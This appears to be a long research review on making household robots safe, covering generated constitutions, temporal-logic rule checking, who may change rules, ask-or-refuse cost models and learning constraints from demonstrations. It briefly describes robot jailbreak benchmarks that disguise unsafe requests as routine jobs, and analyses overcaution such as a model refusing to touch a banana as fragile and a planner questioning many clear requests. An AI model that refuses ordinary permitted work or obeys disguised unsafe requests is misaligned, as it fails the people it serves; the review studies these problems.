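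The winning constitution was also the best of many, and the top score in a large group is usually partly luck. Luck has less effect when there are more labelled questions. With 500, chance could easily move a score of about 85% by 3 points in either direction. Testing the winner again on new questions would give a score that isn't inflated by picking the best of many.

The generated constitutions can also be expected to do well because the method that produced them produced many of the situations in the benchmark. Rules written from edited photographs are likely to suit questions about edited photographs, an advantage that Asimov's laws and other rules written by people did not have. People voted on the correct answers, which limits the problem, but a model had chosen the situations.

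Newer models may also have less need for a constitution as a defence against manipulation. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. That month it also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test that disguises unsafe requests as routine jobs. Google did not present the 99.5% as a score on that test, and the figure isn't comparable with those from 2025. But if a model can resist nearly all such attempts without a constitution, the main reason to give it a long one is to improve its answers to ordinary requests.

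### When amending helps

The effect of amending varied widely between constitutions. Five passes raised one generated set from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten passes lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Before it was amended, the generated set did worse than Asimov's Three Laws. Its rules came from particular bad outcomes and may have been too broad. For example, a rule that bans knives near children because of one picture would also stop the robot from laying the table. Testing the rule against an imagined family dinner would expose this fault, and amending it would be a real improvement.

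Asimov's laws are different because each one applies to almost everything. A model looking for exceptions to "a robot may not injure a human being" will find plenty, including vaccinations, haircuts that nick an ear and pulling someone roughly out of the path of a car. After ten passes, the law may contain enough exceptions to excuse nearly anything. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in both their rules and their number of passes, and they don't show which made the difference. Amending Asimov's laws five times and the generated set ten times would help separate the two effects.

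Engineers can't assume that more passes make a constitution better. They need labelled cases to decide when to stop, and if they use the same cases to calculate the final score, that score will be too high.

Invented cases also lack an outside check, because the model's own output is the only evidence that a case is realistic, that the rule gets it wrong and that the new wording fixes it. The AutoSpec program, which revises expert rules, works from recordings. For household robots, Ma and colleagues used 100 recordings of simulated robots doing jobs such as fetching a laptop. Of these, 52 were unsafe, and the average recording had 5.1 events. A revision based on them has to fit events that happened, at least in a simulator. But 100 short recordings contain few unusual situations, while a model can generate one involving a toddler and a tablecloth in seconds. It would make sense to use invented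 cases to suggest amendments and then use recordings to reject the bad amendments.

### Long constitutions and short ones

The best constitution was about 298,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. This is about 900 times the length of Asimov's three laws.

A long list of specific rules leaves less to interpretation than general rules do. "Do not put a hot drink on a tablecloth that a small child can pull" is clear about the tablecloth but doesn't cover a mug on a wobbly stool. "Keep hot drinks away from small children" covers both, as well as places nobody has photographed. But the model has to interpret "hot", "small" and "away", and may interpret them differently on another day.

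A general term can also cover too much. Sermanet and colleagues describe a case in which a banana triggered a refusal because the model classified it as fragile. Bananas do bruise, but a rule about fragile objects presumably exists to protect things like wine glasses, and a robot that can't touch fruit is not much use in a kitchen. A more specific rule that named glass and china would leave out eggs, which also break easily.

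The researchers argue that a constitution inferred from data is an ideal medium for governing a robot's behaviour because people can read and modify it. This argument is more persuasive for a single rule than for the whole document. If the robot refuses to pick up a banana, an engineer can search for "fragile", find the sentence and change it, which is much easier than correcting behaviour learned by a neural network. But reading all 50,000 words takes more than three hours, and a reader who finished would be unlikely to notice that a rule on page 12 conflicted with one on page 140. If the average rule has 150 characters, the constitution contains about 2,000 rules, or almost 2 million pairs to compare. A language model could search for conflicts, but people would then be relying on a model to check rules that a model generated.

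Sima and colleagues give some evidence that a short list of rules can cover many household risks. They turned 20 abstract safety principles into rules about tagged objects. Fourteen of the rules depend on what the robot is about to do, and six depend on the order of events. About 80% of the 388 hidden risks in IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks, fell under at least one rule.

This is a surprisingly high share for so few rules. It can't be compared with the 84.3% for the long constitution, because a rule can apply to a risk without preventing the harm, and a model can answer a question correctly without a rule. But the result does suggest that the two kinds of list could work together, with a few general rules covering the common dangers and specific ones dealing with the remaining fifth, about 78 risks here. An engineer could then tell what each specific rule was for, which is hard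 when a single process generates 2,000 of them.

### Dangers without a hospital record

The great strength of injury records is that every accident in them really happened. But they describe accidents among people looking after themselves and each other, and a robot will make different mistakes.

Suppose adults make hot drinks near toddlers 10 million times. They leave the mug within the toddler's reach once in 10,000 times, and hand it to the toddler once in 10 million. The records will then reflect about 1,000 mistakes of the first kind and one of the second, so anyone ranking rules by frequency will put the rule against the second near the bottom. But the second mistake is rare because adults have common sense, which a robot may lack. Suppose a robot misjudges who asked for the tea and hands the mug to the toddler once in 10,000 times. If it also leaves the mug within reach that often,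 the two mistakes are equally common for the robot, and the second is probably worse.

Other harms come from the ways a robot's body differs from a person's. A person who steps on a child's hand feels it and moves, but a robot with a rigid foot might not detect the hand. A robot that loses power might fall on the child or keep hold of her sleeve. Hospitals will have few such cases to record until robots are common in homes, and many people will have been hurt before there are enough cases to show a pattern.

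Researchers can't fill this gap with experiments, because filming robots as they injure people would be unethical. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore alters real footage of robots at work to show hazardous outcomes, much as the ASIMOV project edited photographs. It provides 12,000 clips for training and 1,200 hazardous ones for testing, in six categories. The clips are meant to train models to anticipate the hazard and refuse before the robot moves, but they could also be a source of rules about harms that only robots cause. People judged whether the robot in each clip completed its task, and automated measures rated how realistic the picture looked. Neither check shows whether real robots would cause these accidents, or how often, so the clips can suggest a rule but not its priority.

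Near misses are absent from hospital data too. If a mother catches a kettle as it tips, nobody goes to hospital, even though the kettle was in the wrong place. Burns that people treat at home under the cold tap are also missing.

Hospital records also leave out much of what most families would consider harm. A robot can break a glass pitcher, flood a bathroom or throw away a child's drawing without sending anyone to the emergency department. Injuries to dogs appear in vets' files, if anywhere. Food poisoning from a cloth used on raw chicken is an illness rather than an injury, and the patient may never connect it with the cloth. The planning benchmark built partly from NEISS does count damage to the robot and to surrounding objects as harm, but those categories may have come from its other sources.

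The sample is also American. Electric kettles are much less common in American kitchens than in British ones, so a constitution with priorities based on NEISS would probably rank kettle hazards too low for a family in Leeds.

### The claim to cover rare situations

Sermanet and colleagues argue that generating rules from real-world data lets a constitution cover the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare for a person to think of. They also say that no constitution is perfect. The two claims are compatible if the first means that generated rules cover more of these rare situations than handwritten rules do. This is plausible, since a model can process images of far more rooms than a committee could visit. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may encounter.

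The alignment rate is poor evidence for even the modest version. It measures the answers of a model given a constitution, but in normal mode the model answered correctly 83.6% of the time without one. If the model correctly objects to carrying a full kettle over a sleeping dog, it may be following a rule about dogs in those 298,000 characters, or it may have objected without such a rule.

A stricter test would remove every picture with an animal in it, generate a constitution from the rest, and have people check whether any of its rules would protect a dog. If some did, that would show that the rules extend beyond the pictures they came from. The later ASIMOV benchmarks test how models behave, not which dangers a written set of rules leaves out.

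## Rules given by the people in the home

A generated constitution may include a rule against serving nuts to anyone with an allergy, but only the family knows that the younger daughter can't eat cashews. Residents also know that nobody may enter the study on weekdays, that the chipped blue jug belonged to a great-grandmother, and that the grandfather takes his heart tablets at eight every morning. None of this appears in hospital records, product labels or a photograph of the house.

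Suppose the grandfather forgets that he has had his tablets and asks the robot for them at nine. The family's rule might be:

G(DoseTaken → X(¬RobotGivesDose W NextMorning))

This rule means that after any dose, the robot must not give him another until the next morning. DoseTaken has to become true even when his daughter gives him the tablets, so somebody must tell the robot when she does. The rule also goes out of date as soon as his doctor changes the prescription.

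### From a spoken rule to a formula

Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a 2024 paper from Brown University, describe a module that takes rules in English and enforces them on a robot whose planner is a language model. One of their test rules is that the robot must close the fridge if it has ever opened it. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to things and matches them to a fixed vocabulary of predicates. It translates the sentence with placeholders and then puts the predicates back, which might give:

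G(FridgeOpen → F ¬FridgeOpen)

A person who knows temporal logic then confirms or rejects the formula. Software joins all the confirmed formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks the robot's status under each rule. Before every step, a monitor uses the automaton to check the planner's next action. It blocks any action that would break a rule and rejects any plan that ends with the fridge open.

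If the software only blocks an action, the planner is likely to propose something similar again, so a language model explains the violation and the software adds the explanation to the planner's prompt. In one example, the planner proposes walking straight to the bathroom, but the rules require it to visit the living room before the bathroom and the bedroom before the living room. After two explanations, it produces the right order.

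The researchers tried this on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting four rooms. The other also included rules about objects, such as the fridge rule.

| Planner | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation |
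|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Checking the formulas improved both measures, because a mistranslated rule can block harmless actions as well as allow harmful ones. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the Safety Chip again prevented every violation. A planner with the rules in its prompt avoided violations in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. When a task contradicted the rules, the Safety Chip abandoned the task, but the other planners went ahead with it.

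In the two-task robot trial, Yang and colleagues assumed that the formulas and predicates were right. They also had logic experts write the English rules and confirm the translations, and they left a dialogue for untrained users to future work. A parent who can't read a formula can't confirm it, but could confirm an example such as "I may leave the fridge open while I put the shopping away. Is that right?"

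### Voting on the translation

If no expert is available, the software can still remove some of the translator's random mistakes. *SELP*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Xiong and colleagues at Purdue University, describes a method called equivalence voting. A language model explains and paraphrases the command 20 times, and a translator writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, 200 in all. Spot, the program that SENTINEL uses to check grammar, then tests which formulas are logically equivalent. For example, G(A → ¬B) and G(¬(A ∧ B)) look different but allow the same behaviour, so they go in one group. The software then uses a formula from the largest group.

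Voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for commands about moving coloured blocks. The researchers reason that the majority is very likely to be right if the translator is right more than half the time, although this again assumes fairly independent mistakes. Wu and colleagues generated most of their test sentences from formulas, so each had one correct translation, but instructions from a parent leaving the house don't always have just one.

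### One sentence, two formulas

Take "Keep the knives away from the kids." It could mean that the robot mustn't hold a knife near a child:

G(ChildNear → ¬HoldingKnife)

Or it could mean that the robot mustn't put a knife where a child could get it:

G(PutsDownKnife → KnifeOutOfReach)

| What the robot might do | Rule about holding knives | Rule about putting them down |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a knife past the toddler to a high rack | Forbidden | Allowed |
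| Leave a knife on the coffee table while the children are at school | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Take a knife from the toddler and put it on the rack | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ignore a knife that a parent left on the coffee table | Allowed | Allowed |

The parent would probably object to the last row, so neither formula is quite what they meant. They may want both rules, with an exception for taking a knife away from a child, plus a requirement that the robot move any knife it finds within a child's reach. They also haven't said whether the rules cover butter knives or a 14-year-old son.

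A vote can't settle which reading the parent meant. If 60% of the translations are about holding knives, that reading will nearly always win, even if the parent meant the other one. But a close vote between two large groups suggests that the sentence is ambiguous. Software can then look for a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids, and the robot can ask about it: "May I leave a knife on the coffee table while the children are at school?" The parent can answer that without learning any logic.

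### Rules about where to go and how fast

Some household rules need less translation because they only restrict the robot's movement. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter for mobile robots that accepts such rules while the robot is running. The filter handles places to avoid ("do not go beneath tables"), limits on speed ("slow down on the carpet") and vaguer wishes such as "be quiet around the bed". A language model turns each instruction into a short form with a type, an object, a distance and limits on speed and turning. If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, the model is supposed to ask for clarification.

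The robot then finds the bed with its camera and depth sensor and marks it on a map. At every control step, the filter simulates possible movements a short way ahead. If the planned movement would leave too small a margin, the filter replaces it with a safer one. For the vague wishes, the robot breaks the rule only if it is both too close and too fast, so it may still pass close to the bed if it moves slowly.

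In examples from the tests, the robot reached its goal and followed the instructions, whereas with a filter that accounted only for obstacles, it didn't follow them. But the method assumes that the surroundings stay still, which isn't true when a toddler is moving around, and Feng and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety. The form has no field for what the robot is carrying or what happened earlier, so it can't hold the knife rules or the tablet rule. The list of active rules also has a maximum length, so a designer using the method in a home would have to make sure that a new rule about the carpet couldn't replace one about the stairs.

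### When to act, ask or refuse

A robot that asked about every request would be safe and very annoying. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats the choice as a matter of expected cost. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible for this robot, or unsafe, and "unsafe" includes instructions from somebody with no right to give them. The robot can carry out the instruction, ask, or refuse. Each combination has a cost:

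| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose somebody says "Give Grandpa his tablets", and the robot estimates a 10% chance that he has already had them. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from obeying, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 from asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from refusing, so the robot asks. With these values, it would obey without asking if the chance were below about 5%, which seems reckless for heart medicine. If the loss from a double dose were set at 100 instead of 20, the robot would ask unless the chance was below about 1%. A family or a manufacturer can change this setting without retraining anything.

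Getting the probabilities is harder. Derner asks a language model ten times which of the four kinds an instruction is, then once more to score its ambiguity, impossibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these answers. The scores are necessary because the ten answers usually agree even when they are wrong. One language model classified 199 household test instructions as clear all ten times, but 38 of them were labelled otherwise. Equivalence voting could be overconfident in the same way.

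On 441 further household instructions, six configurations of small language models had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction with CATWAY, compared with 0.83 when the models simply chose an action and 0.57 when the prompt also stated the penalties. CATWAY carried out none of the 96 unsafe household instructions, even when a scripted person insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The simpler methods also carried out very few, so most of the reduction came from handling the other instructions better.

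CATWAY's improvement came partly from asking more often. It asked about roughly 29% of the household instructions, although only 20% were ambiguous, and it carried out 72% of the clear ones straight away, compared with 92% for the models that simply chose. If a family made 40 clear requests a day, CATWAY would question or refuse about 11 of them, compared with about 3 for the other models. The test used only text, and Derner chose the penalty for asking a question, since nobody had asked a household how much an interruption matters.

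### How many questions people tolerate

The available studies suggest that people don't mind some questions. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy away everyday objects in a simulated home while teaching a robot about them through smart glasses. In one round, participants decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, it asked up to three questions per object, during the tidying in one round and afterwards in the other. Eleven participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred choosing what to tell the robot. Questions during the task felt somewhat more disruptive than later ones, though the evidence was weak. Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds.

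*Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who answered a text assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and felt less need to double-check the assistant's answers. They didn't rate those answers as significantly more useful.

Neither study shows how many questions a family would tolerate in daily life after months with the robot. The tidying session lasted an hour, and its participants were aged 19 to 33 and weren't dealing with anything as urgent as a crying baby. A sensible designer would have the robot interrupt people only when the answer could change which action is safe, and hold other questions for a quiet moment.

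### Who may change a rule

A robot also needs a way to determine whose answer counts. Tsai and colleagues propose what they call an embodied instruction hierarchy, under which a guest can't lift a homeowner's ban on entering a room. Models that turn images and instructions directly into movements generally treat all text alike, so putting a safety rule at the top of the prompt gives it no special authority. Tsai and colleagues would give the model the current request and the protection as separate inputs. The protection would specify the physical outcome to preserve, who set the protection, and the scope within which it may change. A check outside the model would decide who may change it.

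What the robot sees could activate a protection or make it more specific, but couldn't rewrite it. One family might apply the idea like this:

| Source | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Stay out of the study" | Sets the rule and can lift it |
| Guest | "Fetch my coat from the study" | Counts as a request, which the rule blocks |
| Child of six | "I'm allowed Grandpa's tablets" | Changes nothing |
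| Carer | "His tablets are at noon from now on" | Changes the time of the dose but no other rule |
| Warning label | "Do not mix with bleach" | Reveals a hazard, so an existing rule applies |

The safety policy in *LEASH* is similar. It treats text in the scene as evidence, so a note on the medicine cabinet saying that robots may open it gives no permission. It also doesn't let a user's approval override a hard safety constraint, so even the owner couldn't authorize the robot to hand a toddler a hot mug.

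Restrictions can do harm, so it can be risky to let anyone add one but only a few people remove one. If a visiting cousin tells the robot never to enter the grandfather's room, the grandfather may not get his tablets. The robot also has to recognize who is speaking, which is difficult when someone shouts from upstairs. Tsai and colleagues haven't tested their proposal, and they leave open whether a model would keep the two inputs separate after further training or in a long conversation.

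Software can also compare a new request with the standing rules before the robot starts. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check that every sequence of events allowed by a new formula is also allowed by the existing ones. If a parent says "Leave the soup on until I'm back", the formula might be:

StoveOn U ParentBack

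The formula allows the robot to go upstairs while the soup simmers, which breaks the rule about unattended stoves. The check produces that sequence as a counterexample, and a language model revises the formula so that the robot stays in the kitchen. In Li and colleagues' tests on driving, none of the final formulas violated the safety rules. But a formula that is impossible to satisfy would also pass, because it allows no sequences of actions. The robot should tell the parent what has changed.

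### When residents disagree

Two people with equal authority may give the robot opposite rules. If the father says the toddler may have grapes cut in half and the mother says no grapes at all, the robot can follow the stricter rule until they agree. Other disputes have no stricter side. Suppose the grandfather has started to wander at night, so his daughter wants the back door locked. Her husband wants it unlocked in case of fire:

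G(Night → BackDoorLocked)

G(Night → ¬BackDoorLocked)

The robot cannot obey both rules at night. It can report the conflict and ask the couple to settle it, ideally before they go to bed. A lock that releases when the smoke alarm sounds would be better than either rule.

Current models are weakest when several people are involved. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested them as controllers of a simulated household robot in 750 short episodes. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, passed 92% of the episodes with an older married couple, but only 77% of those designed around several people with different knowledge or competing wishes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 71% of the second group.

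The same models followed house rules well once someone had stated them. Kim and colleagues reversed the customs in 11 episodes, for example by having the robot serve children before their elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had followed the original custom, it also followed the reversed one. A family with unusual rules may therefore only need to state them clearly.

Telling a model how to rank its owners' values seems to work less well. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models on household scenes with several reasonable actions. Without such instructions, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. When the prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Sometimes they failed to identify which action served the value, and sometimes they kept to their usual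 choice. A resident who cares most about privacy would do better with a specific rule about the bathroom camera than with a request to respect her privacy.

*COMMET* (2025) covers cases where another person gives the robot a command in the middle of a job. GPT-4o uses a summary of the user's preferences to predict how that user would want to resolve the conflict. This could spare the robot from having to ask who gets the kitchen table, but it doesn't help the couple with the back door, because both of them are users.

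### Rules that seem too obvious to mention

There seems to be little or no research on which safety rules people volunteer to a home robot. The closest evidence comes from the tidying study, in which people taught a robot facts about objects, such as who owned a cup and what it was for. Participants reported more effort in working out what the robot still didn't know when they had to decide for themselves what to teach (4.67 on a seven-point scale) than when the robot asked questions during the task (2.72). One participant said he would leave out anything that seemed obvious, and another hadn't thought of explaining which cups were for which drinks.

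If people treat safety rules in the same way, they will mention the cashews and the study but not the cat that likes to sleep in the tumble dryer. They may also forget to say that the jug is precious, because everyone in the house has known it for years. Questions from the robot helped participants but didn't remove the problem. One participant wondered whether the facts the robot hadn't asked about were unnecessary or had been overlooked, and couldn't tell who was responsible for them.

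Hu and colleagues' system chooses its questions by listing the jobs a robot might do with an object and checking which facts it lacks. A safety version could ask about allergies before the first meal and about the jug before the first dusting. It would still miss the cat in the dryer unless a designer or a model had already listed animals in dryers as a hazard. The robot will learn some rules only when a resident corrects it.

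## Learning constraints from demonstrations, corrections and failures

Families also show a robot rules that they never state. Suppose a robot watches a mother carry tea from the kitchen to the sitting room ten times. About half of the good routes cross the nursery, but she always goes round by the hall. The robot could reasonably infer that it should keep out of the nursery, even though she never told it to. Methods that make this kind of inference are called inverse constraint learning. They compare what people did with what would have suited them better, and look for a rule that explains the difference.

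### Inferring a ban from ten cups of tea

The program starts with a reward, a number for how good a path is apart from any rules. Here, shorter paths have higher rewards. It assumes that the mother chooses well among the permitted paths, though not perfectly. For a candidate constraint C:

P(path | C) = exp(reward) / Z(C) if the path satisfies C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. If a constraint bans something the mother did, the probability of the demonstrations drops to zero. If it bans only things she didn't do, Z(C) shrinks and the demonstrations become more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as many high-reward paths as possible without removing any that the mother took.

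Ten independent trips would all avoid the nursery with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001, if it were not banned, and with probability 1 if it were. The table compares the nursery with two other rooms.

| Room | Share of good routes that cross it | Chance that ten trips avoid it without a ban | How much likelier a ban makes this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 times |
| Study | 10% | 35% | 2.9 times |
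| Cellar | 0% | 100% | No difference |

Nobody carrying tea to the sitting room has a reason to enter the cellar, so the ten trips don't show whether the cellar is safe or has rotten stairs.

The nursery result is strong evidence of a ban, but not proof. If the robot initially gave a ban a 1% chance, it should now give it about 91%. This calculation assumes that the trips are independent. If the mother goes round by the hall out of habit, ten trips count for little more than one, and the factor falls from 1,024 towards 2. Or perhaps the baby was asleep each time, and the right rule is G(BabyAsleep → ¬RobotInNursery). The robot can learn that rule only if it has a predicate for the baby being asleep and has watched people while the baby was awake.

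### Walking round an obstacle

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses this formula to rank possible bans. If the program could combine bans freely, it would forbid everything the demonstrators hadn't done. It therefore adds one ban at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next ban would barely improve its predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of bans, which serves the same purpose.

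In one experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned how people crossed the same space when it was empty. From the new paths, it correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three free squares of floor. A looser stopping rule would have identified more of the obstacle but might also have produced more false bans. In a separate simulation, the program missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without a ban, and its absence was little evidence of one.

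The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If the mother cuts through the nursery once because the baby is choking, the program can no longer infer the ban. A similar problem arises when people can safely do something that a robot may not be able to. An adult carrying a full kettle can usually step over a sleeping dog, but the robot might well fall. Once the robot has seen an adult do this, the method can't produce a rule against it.

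A robot that is wrong about the demonstrator's reward will infer false rules. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so most methods assume that the reward is known. If a mother walks around the toys on a nursery floor because she dislikes stepping over them, a robot that assumes she cares only about distance will conclude that stepping over them is forbidden. When people demonstrate by remote control, clumsy controls and blocked views can also keep them from showing the best behaviour, according to *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025). For example, an operator may never reach behind the kettle because they can't see there.

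### Watching more than one job

A robot that has only watched people carry tea might conclude that the bedrooms are off limits. Watching someone put the laundry away would correct that. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) looks for constraints that people respect whatever they are doing, such as not breaking plates. Its program works out the best behaviour for each task under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalize anything in that behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. It repeats these two steps.

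One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through walls but was penalized for doing so. The program had to infer the walls from expert paths to ten goals. With demonstrations for only one goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them didn't work either. A single constraint learned from all ten sets of demonstrations came close to the real maze.

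Kim and colleagues also calculate that, to identify a constraint exactly, their program would need as many suitably different expert behaviours as there are combinations of situation and action. A kitchen with 1,000 possible situations and 10 actions would require 10,000, and a real kitchen has far more situations. They therefore guarantee only that, with enough tasks, the learned constraint will work well on average for new tasks of the same sort. Such a constraint could still fail on the one request in 5,000 that involves a kettle full of vinegar.

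A robot can learn constraints faster by choosing which demonstrations to request. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the program picks start and end points where it is uncertain and requests demonstrations between them. It learned more accurate constraints this way than by picking the points at random. A household robot could ask someone to fetch a jar from the cellar and watch how they go down the stairs.

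*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) deals with excessive caution differently, by scoring each action on both its expected reward and its estimated safety. This makes the robot less likely to refuse everything unfamiliar. But a large enough reward might outweigh a danger, so a designer would probably still want firm limits to prevent scalds and falls. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' approach to train such a limit, a control barrier function like the one that slows a kettle near a child.

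### Temporal-logic formulas from setting a table

The cloth rule depends on what happened earlier, so a ban on places or actions can't express it. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that infers temporal-logic formulas, which can express such rules. Each formula combines three sorts of clause: conditions that must always hold, tasks that the demonstrator must eventually complete, and tasks that must happen in a certain order. The designers supply the predicates, and the program calculates how probable each combination of clauses is, given the demonstrations.

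Six people set a dinner table 71 times while motion sensors tracked the crockery and their wrists. The correct specification included an invariant, much like a safety rule, that the wrists must never come too close to a centrepiece. It also required people to put out the pieces needed for the meal and to place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

The researchers tried two sets of starting assumptions about likely orderings. With one, the correct formula was always among the program's five most probable. With the other, the program's best guess after all 71 demonstrations had an extra clause requiring the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had set that rule, but only four demonstrations had broken it.

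The program's weighting helps to explain this. It follows what *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) calls the size principle: the stricter of two formulas that fit the data is more likely to have produced it. Each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies doubles the demonstration's likelihood. A demonstration that breaks the formula cancels out about four that satisfy it, so the four exceptions offset only about 16 of the 67 demonstrations in which the fork went first. The program can therefore keep a real rule despite an occasional lapse, which Scobee and Sastry's method can't do, but it also treats habits as rules.

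In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019), a robot keeps several candidate formulas instead of settling on one, gives each a probability, and takes them all into account when it plans. Putting the fork down first takes no extra effort, so the robot can do that in case the order matters. When it can't satisfy every candidate this easily, it would do better to ask.

### Learning limits from video

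The table-setting study used motion sensors, which few homes have. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses video with depth measurements instead. The software marks points on each object and tracks them. If the demonstrator's path bends around an obstacle instead of taking the shorter straight line, the software uses the path's closest distance to the obstacle as the required clearance. It infers limits on tilt in a similar way.

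In one video, a person carries a mug to a container and pours from it. The rule "keep the mug upright" applies on the way to the container but not during the pour. The researchers specified which type of limit applied at each stage, and the program worked out when each stage began and how strict the limit should be. A robot arm then repeated the task five times from different starting positions without breaking a learned limit.

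In 1,000 simulated trials of carrying a cup past an obstacle, the method always kept to the learned limits. ReKep, a system in which a vision-language model proposes the constraints, kept to them in 64.9% of trials. But ReKep avoided the obstacle in 97.7% of trials, so the difference in collisions was much smaller. On the real arm, the learned clearance was off by 4.5 centimetres when carrying a cup and 2 centimetres when pouring. The larger error hardly matters next to a chair but could matter a lot next to a child's hand. The researchers add a safety margin for errors like these.

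### Corrections, interventions and emergency stops

Demonstrations show a robot only what people accept. When a resident stops the robot, it also learns about something they don't accept. Suppose the robot is carrying a frying pan from the stove to the table, past a toddler in a high chair, and the child's mother pushes the robot's arm back over the worktop. The robot can now compare the path it planned with the one she preferred. The rule it learns has to forbid the first and allow the second, but many rules do that. Here are three, with what each implies for later jobs.

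| Possible rule | Carry a hot pan past an adult | Put a cold plate on the high chair | Carry hot soup past the toddler on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hot things away from children | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep the frying pan over the worktop | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep everything away from the high chair | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Most people would guess the first rule because they know about burns. A program given only the positions of the pan, the arm and the chair has no basis for choosing it over the others. The robot can discard the third rule if, in an earlier demonstration, the father put a plate on the high chair. It can also ask about a case where the remaining rules give different results, as it would with an ambiguous spoken rule.

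Shah and colleagues' program can also learn from runs labelled unacceptable, but a single failure does little to narrow down the possible formulas. Suppose two formulas, one with two clauses and one with three, both classify a run correctly. If the run was acceptable, it favours the three-clause formula by a factor of two. If it was unacceptable, it favours the two-clause formula by a factor of only 7/6, because a run can break a formula in many ways and the label doesn't identify which clause it broke.

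In an intervention, the person takes control and finishes the job. This gives the robot a short demonstration that starts from a bad position, such as a tilted pan above a child, which ordinary demonstrations would never include. But the intervention comes later than the moment that alarmed the person. If the person takes a second to react and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the arm has travelled half a metre in that time. A program that treats only the instant of the intervention as unsafe will put the boundary in the wrong place, so it should also take the preceding seconds into account.

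An emergency stop provides even less information. It shows that somebody wanted the robot to stop, but not what it should have done instead. The reason may also have been unrelated to danger, such as a father wanting quiet when the phone rang. A lack of stops is weak evidence too, because there may have been no adult in the kitchen to object when the robot carried a pan past a toddler.

### Turning a failure into a rule

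Suppose the robot puts a full kettle down on a folded tea towel. The towel slides towards the edge of the worktop, and the father catches the kettle before anyone is hurt. The robot's log may show where the towel was, how hot the water was and when the kettle began to move. The father might report only that the robot nearly dropped the kettle, which would lead an engineer to check the gripper instead of the towel.

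Near misses like this should be much more common than injuries, so an engineer can learn from them sooner. But the robot has to detect them. If the kettle had slid three centimetres and stopped, the father might not have looked up. The SafeManip template that requires a released object to come to rest could flag such a slide automatically.

The engineer must then decide how broad the new rule should be. One test is to replay the robot's recent work and count how many harmless actions each version of the rule would have blocked. In this invented example, the log contains 600 times when the robot put something down without trouble.

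| Proposed rule | Harmless actions blocked | Covers a hot casserole on a napkin? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't put the kettle on the blue tea towel | 0 | No |
| Don't put hot liquids on loose cloth | 3 | Yes |
| Don't put anything on cloth | 140 | Yes |

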